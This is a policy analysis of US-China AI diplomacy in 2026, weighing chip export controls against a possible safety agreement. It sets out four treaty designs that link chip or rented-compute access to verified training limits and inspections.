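At a meeting of about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of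 rare joint meeting* (2026)).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

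These commitments require little of either side. Neither has to limit training runs or admit inspectors, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

### Whether chips were on the table

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips shortly before the May summit in Beijing. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed the chips, but the two governments treated them as a trade question. The Next Web described chips as part of the same negotiation as rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers need for magnets and motors. China's rare-earth exports were still about half what they had been before it restricted them in 2025. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a mutual de-escalation in which the United States eased its controls on chips such as the H200 and China suspended its controls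 on rare earths until November 2026.

The September summit results that Fortune reported covered tariffs, coal and rare earths but included no change to the chip controls. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls by announcing curbs on remote access to AI chips, which took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry objected that the curbs went against deals the two leaders had struck, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention chips.

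After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could license because Trump had taken a "very firm line". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested the leaders might start with farm trade because AI and chip controls were more contentious (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

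The link to rare earths limits how useful chips are as a bargaining term in AI talks. If Washington eases a control to get rare earths, it can't offer the same concession again in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centers. The H200 is also a somewhat weaker offer than it was. Bessent acknowledged a "paucity of orders" from China, where the government has been holding back imports. Beijing would probably be more interested in Blackwell chips, which Washington refuses to sell, or rented compute, which Washington has just restricted.

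### The argument that controls buy time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to slow its AI development and keep its chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI is increasingly building its own successors and could outrun its developers' ability to control it. He thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

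A country can accept such a delay more easily if its rival is far behind. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country with a two-year lead might spend perhaps six months of it on safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls export controls "a major contributor" to the American advantage and asks for tighter ones. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

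The actual lead is much shorter than two years. Finke estimates it at about seven months. On that estimate, if American developers stopped for six months while Chinese developers kept up their pace, about one month would remain. Gan's model, in which the follower also slows down, is more favorable to the United States. But the lead is still small, and a longer American delay would probably need Chinese cooperation.

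In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the incident channel. This position rules out offering China chip access in return, since the American lead depends on withholding chips. China would need other reasons to cooperate, such as fear of losing control of AI or the prospect of an American slowdown.

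Those reasons may be enough for an incident channel, which helps both countries and requires little of either. They are less likely to persuade China to open its data centers to foreign inspectors while the United States is still trying to keep it from getting chips for them.

### The argument that controls destroy trust

Chinese officials say the controls violate what the two presidents agreed. In May both governments adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they interpret it differently. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Chinese foreign minister's interpretation includes keeping competition within "proper limits". Under that interpretation, a new chip restriction can violate the agreement even if the United States never promised to leave its controls unchanged.

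Some critics outside government also think the American strategy works against an agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the October 2022 controls as unilateral measures to slow China's progress while American companies pushed ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Beijing might conclude it had to catch up before that happened, and would then have less reason to accept limits.

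The events of 2026 give this argument only partial support. The curbs of November 16 did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. The May and September agreements came while most of the controls were in force. So the controls have not prevented agreements that demand little, but they could still prevent one that would require China to reveal what it owns and rely on American promises for years.

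Export controls could complicate inspections under an agreement. An honest declaration of China's data centers would reveal many of its smuggled chips, and the serial numbers could lead American investigators to the dealers who supplied them. Complying with the agreement would therefore mean helping the United States enforce the controls. Negotiators could avoid this by granting an amnesty for chips that China declared by a certain date, or by barring inspectors from passing on serial numbers. Either step would require the United States to give up some enforcement.

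The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* draws on decades of arms control to propose verification that can work amid rivalry and low trust. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles despite deep distrust, which is good evidence that trust doesn't have to come first. But inspections only discourage cheating if a country that is caught faces consequences.

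### What China could lose by cheating

Suppose an agreement limits training, and breaking the limit in secret would be worth 30 units to China. Let p be the chance that inspectors detect the violation, and L the value of the access to compute that China would lose as a result. If nothing else is at stake, China has reason to comply when:

p × L > 30

The present controls have already cut off most of China's access to chips. If China has only 20 units left to lose, would gain 30 by cheating, and has an even chance of being caught, its expected loss is 10, so it gains more than it loses by cheating. Better inspections would not solve this, because China would lose only 20 units even if inspectors caught every violation.

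The threat to remove chip access works only if China already has some access to lose. If the United States first restored enough access to put 100 at stake, the expected loss from a violation, at the same 50% chance of detection, would be 50, and China would do better by complying.

The numbers are invented, and China has more to lose than this simple version allows. Its companies still rent compute abroad, and some have approval to buy H200s. The United States could respond to cheating with tariffs. It could also leave the agreement and resume full-speed development, which would be a stronger threat if the American lead is large. Amodei's side can therefore argue that the controls strengthen one penalty while weakening another. But resuming the race would also bring back the risks the agreement was meant to reduce, so China might doubt that Washington would do it over a minor violation.

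The United States can withhold only future chip shipments as a penalty, because it can't easily take back chips that are already running in China.

### Published proposals and four designs

Most published proposals for an AI agreement, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, focus more on limiting or inspecting chips than on offering them in exchange for concessions. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. That would give negotiators in the current talks a practical task before they had to settle the dispute over chips.

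In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they meet its standards.

The table lists four ways an agreement could treat chips. No government appears to have proposed any of them. Licensing by treaty membership is adapted from the ozone treaty and resembles Amodei's coalition. The other three are hypothetical and draw on existing US rules and the terms of earlier treaties.

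| Design | What the United States gives | What China gives |
|---|---|---|
| Later duties for China, with controls kept | Acceptance of a delay | A fixed date for accepting limits, and data in the meantime |
| Equal duties, with licenses eased in stages | More and better chips after each verified period | Limits and inspections from the start |
| Licenses based on treaty membership | An end to refusals based on the arms embargo | The same limits as other members |
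| Rented compute only | Permission for data centers outside China to serve Chinese companies | Limits, and acceptance that suppliers can cut off the service |

### Later duties, with controls kept

A grace period that did not include chip access would require the least from American export officials, because no license policy would have to change. To make it verifiable, the agreement could require China to declare its large data centers before the grace period begins and update the declaration every year, as the Montreal Protocol requires for ozone-depleting chemicals. Inspectors could then check the declarations for a sample of sites against electricity records and purchase orders.

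The design may fail at the beginning because a higher cap is worth little to China while it is short of chips. If Chinese chip production grows quickly, American officials will worry that China could overtake the United States during the delay.

The end of the grace period is also a weak point. When China's duties begin, it will have more chips of its own than at the start, and the controls will still keep it from buying most American chips. If it then announces that it needs another three years, the United States will have few chip sales left to withhold. The ozone treaty dealt with this problem better, because China received money in installments that depended on meeting its targets.

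The design would work better for testing and reporting duties than for caps on compute, but Washington would still need something other than chips to withhold if China missed the deadline.

### Licenses eased in stages

Here China accepts the same duties as the United States from the first day, and each period of verified compliance brings it better access to chips. One possible schedule is:

1. China declares its large data centers and the chips in them. The existing policy on H200s stays in place.
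2. After inspectors have confirmed the declaration, BIS adopts a presumption of approval for H200s going to inspected sites.
3. After a year without a serious violation, BIS extends the same treatment to Chinese-owned data centers abroad.
4. After two years, BIS licenses fixed quantities of newer chips.

Inspectors would count chips and compare them with shipments, but they would need another way to learn what the chips were training. Amodei's plan for American companies would place outside evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. Such evaluators could also help inspectors learn how chips are used. If both countries had equal duties, Chinese companies would have to admit them, and so would OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither government would want the other's intelligence officers in those jobs,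 so the evaluators would probably have to come from third countries.

The size of the deliveries matters. Suppose China receives the equivalent of 50,000 H100s a month and inspectors need six months to discover a violation. By the time Washington stopped the shipments, China would have received:

50,000 × 6 = 300,000

That is roughly the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ operations. Smaller deliveries would reduce this risk but would also give China less to lose.

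If Washington discovered a violation with three years of deliveries left, China would forfeit 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If China broke the limits in the last six months of the program, it would forfeit nothing, because the remaining chips would arrive before anyone noticed. The program therefore needs to last as long as the limits do. Frequent advances in chip design help, because each new generation gives China something else to wait for.

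The United States might also fail to keep its side of the agreement. After the 1985 nuclear agreement, Washington spent years adding conditions before it allowed any exports, and China would remember this. To reduce this risk, an AI agreement could require BIS to approve each installment unless inspectors had reported a violation. But if the AI OVERWATCH Act became law, a president could not promise the last step until the act's ban on newer chips had ended. China's strongest response to a missed delivery might be to restrict rare earths again, which could quickly turn a dispute over one installment into a trade war.

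Beijing also has to want the chips. If it continues to block H200 imports, the second and third steps will offer it little.

### Licenses based on treaty membership

The ozone treaty bans trade in controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it. An AI agreement could apply this idea to chips, with licenses available to members in good standing and the strictest controls on everyone else. A treaty body would publish a yearly list of members that had passed inspection, and supplier governments would use it when deciding on licenses. A member that broke the limits would lose its place on the list, as North Korea lost its right to trade in HCFCs.

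China is now treated as an outsider whatever it does about AI safety, because its place in D:5 depends on a 1989 arms embargo. Under this design, it could improve its position by accepting limits and would lose that improvement if it broke them. The deterrent would be strong, since a violation could cut China off from every major supplier at once.

Amodei's coalition shares this structure but has conditions that China would be unlikely to accept. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and help defend one another against their adversaries' AI. Amodei names China as the target of the existing controls, so China would be applying to join an alliance formed largely in response to it. A treaty that China might sign would have to keep the safety standards but drop the mutual defense. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism, arguing that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says,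 governance can't be limited to a democratic coalition, and a body with wider legitimacy should have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

Even under a wider treaty, suppliers could accept the list of compliant members and still refuse them licenses on national security grounds. This problem also weakened earlier promises of nuclear and chemical technology. Suppliers would have some justification, because a Chinese company could obey every training limit and still run military software on the chips. The treaty might therefore require membership for a license without guaranteeing members one. That would protect American discretion but remove much of China's reason to join.

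A country could also join the treaty to stockpile chips and then leave. The treaty would need a rule that chips a member buys stay under inspection after it withdraws. Enforcing that rule against China would be difficult, though refusing to supply spare parts and software updates might help.

The threat of denying chips to countries outside the treaty will probably weaken with time. If Huawei overcomes its memory shortage, China could supply itself and sell chips to other countries outside the treaty.

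The United States would also have to join the treaty. If an American president refused "globalist regulation," he would be asking other countries to accept a treaty his own country had not joined. The treaty's terms would then require Taiwan and the Netherlands to stop supplying American companies.

### Rented compute that suppliers can cut off

The United States could keep advanced chips out of China but let Chinese companies rent them in data centers elsewhere, in return for limits on training. Under the November rule, BIS reviews license applications for these data centers case by case, so it could approve the ones whose customers accept the agreement's terms.

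An operator that rents out chips can limit what a customer trains by limiting the size and length of the contract. At 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s complete about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. At that rate, reaching a limit of 10²⁷ would take about 19 months, so a customer with a 100-day contract of that size could not reach it. The operator would know this without reading the customer's data. But a customer could continue one training run at several operators in turn, so the operators would have to report their contracts to a common register.

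Rented compute is a better deterrent than delivered chips because the operator can cut off the whole supply within hours at any time, and none of the rented hardware is in China. However, the customer can copy a trained model to its own computers before the cut-off. If inspectors discovered an illegal training run a month after it ended, cutting off the service would only prevent the next one.

China's main objection would be that someone else could cut off its access to rented chips, and it could cite the sudden loss of access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Chips located in China are much safer from Washington than computing rented in Malaysia. Chinese companies might also refuse to run military or commercially sensitive work on machines that American suppliers could inspect. They would probably keep that work on Huawei chips at home, where inspectors of rented data centers would never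 see it.

An agreement could require a joint panel to find a violation before chip access is cut off, but allow a short emergency suspension while the panel investigates. This would give China some protection from political disputes but slow the response to violations. For example, during a 90-day investigation, a customer with 50,000 H100s could perform another 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations unless the suspension stayed in force throughout.

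American politics may be the larger obstacle. Bessent presented the restriction of remote access as an achievement a day after Shenzhen, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would add further limits. But licensing rented compute to inspected customers would be a less risky first concession than shipping newer chips, because Washington could reverse it without recovering any hardware. If the arrangement held for a year or two, the two governments would have some evidence about each other's conduct before they negotiated over chip deliveries, and in the meantime China would have access that it could lose.
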